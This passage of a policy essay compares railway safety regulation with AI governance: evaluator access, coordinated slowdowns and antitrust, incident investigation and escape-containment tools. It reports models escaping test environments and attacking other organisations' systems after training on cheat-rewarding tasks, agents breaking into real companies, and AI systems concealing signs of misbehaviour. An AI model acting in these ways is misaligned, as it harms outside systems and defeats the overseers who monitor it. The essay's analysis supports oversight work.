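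Governments could make independent evaluation more secure by guaranteeing evaluators' access in law, so that a developer could no longer end it after a damaging report. Anthropic says companies have pledged to work with independent evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and it has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

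### Slowing down alone and together

Anthropic distinguishes between a single company putting safety ahead of speed and a whole industry agreeing to do so. In April 2026, it put safety first in its own work by pausing changes to its training tasks for about a month. Developers train models on large numbers of these practice tasks, and Anthropic had been producing them faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating or could not be completed without it. The company found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also discovered that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms.

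Anthropic trained a model on 80 of the flawed tasks to see how they would affect it. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that unchecked training tasks can be dangerous, but it doesn't show how much harm the pause prevented, because an ordinary model would not be trained on such a high concentration of flawed tasks.

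An agreement between companies could achieve more. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues helps to show this. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own or the other's capability, and μ and enmity both equal 1. Without an agreement, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, there would be no disasters and each team's expected payoff would double to 0.5.

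Each team could then gain by cheating. If one secretly cut its safety level to *s* while the other kept its promise, the cheat would win with probability 1 − *s*²/2, for a payoff of *s*(1 − *s*²/2). This is highest when *s* is about 0.82, which gives the cheat 0.54 and the honest team 0.33. The chance of disaster would be about 12%, still much lower than the 50% without an agreement, but the honest team would have little reason to keep its own promise once it found out. Each company therefore needs a way to verify what the others are doing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed evaluators inside every leading developer partly for this purpose.

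A joint slowdown might also be illegal. US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could look like one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim may fail because similar public statements don't prove an agreement on their own, but companies that negotiated a real slowdown would take a much greater legal risk.

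Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The case for one is that companies may avoid useful discussions for fear of lawsuits. Guidance from regulators would reassure them about official enforcement but would not stop private customers from suing. The main objection is that the largest developers could use an exemption to protect their profits, for example by agreeing on standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for a waiver. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

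Another solution is regulation, which is how the railway got automatic brakes. Train operators didn't have to negotiate an agreement to install the brakes, because regulations set the same deadline for every operator, so none could save money by refusing. A law setting common safety standards for AI developers would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, though it would bind only developers within that government's jurisdiction.

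### Reporting and investigating incidents

The EU and California already make some reporting compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, but these are mostly incidents that kill or injure someone, or that show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026, so a developer could argue that it didn't have to report a similar case. The railway's independent investigator, by contrast, also examined near misses.

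Wider reporting would help developers learn from one another. At present a company can keep a break-in secret, as Google did at first with Gemini's. But attackers could use a detailed report to repeat a break-in, and competitors could gain useful information from it. A confidential system that shared the lessons without all the details would reduce both risks. The number of reports would still be hard to interpret, because the companies that search hardest will find the most incidents. A developer that never searched would appear to have a cleaner record than Anthropic, which searched its records far more widely after its first disclosures.

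A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR published an outline of how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. It covered the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how to share their findings. The study by Wijk and colleagues later put some of this into practice, but only within a scope agreed with OpenAI. A public investigator with legal powers like those of the Rail Accident Investigation Branch could investigate without an invitation and set its own scope.

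One objection to an AI investigator is that the people who know what happened may refuse to talk. OpenAI staff have reason to be careful while California is suing the company. The railway partly solved this problem by separating investigators from prosecutors, and an AI investigator would need similar legal protection for witnesses.

Reed and colleagues argue more generally that supervision after the event becomes an ineffective way to manage the risks of autonomous AI. An investigation that took a year would probably describe a model that the developer had already replaced. But its lessons about alerts, suppliers and restarts could still apply long after that, and investigators can publish urgent findings early, as they did after Grayrigg.

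The evidence available to investigators may become less reliable, because an AI system, unlike a broken rail, could alter the records. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up signs of misbehaviour, and it wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

### Railway remedies with no AI counterpart

The largest railway remedy missing for AI is approval before an activity begins. From 2000, train operators needed the railway inspectorate to accept their safety cases. Neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to get a regulator's approval before training or releasing a general-purpose model.

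Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October, the US government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than another proposal, the Frontier Act. He doubted that the bill was better than no new law, because it would override so many state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

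AI also has no equivalent of the Rail Safety and Standards Board, whose standards bind companies on both sides of an interface. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded in 2023, publishes shared guidance, but companies don't have to follow it. AI also lacks the kind of authority Professor Uff proposed after Southall, with power over a shared technology across company boundaries. If a change to a model makes thousands of products behave differently, nobody can order the developer, the cloud platforms and the deployers to test it together.

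Developers could more easily copy Network Rail by bringing their outside testing in-house. This would remove the interface with suppliers such as Irregular, but in-house tests can also go wrong. OpenAI was running its own tests when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Smaller deployers can't bring their suppliers' work in-house, because they can't afford to train the models they use.

AI has technical equivalents of a train's automatic brakes, but developers have no legal deadline for installing them. Anthropic's internal hacking tests now use a program called a classifier to detect when a model is trying to escape, block the action and alert a person. Blycha and colleagues describe a system from Nvidia that confines agents and can use separate hardware to isolate one that tries to get out. Nobody has the figures on how often agents escape that could show whether these systems work.
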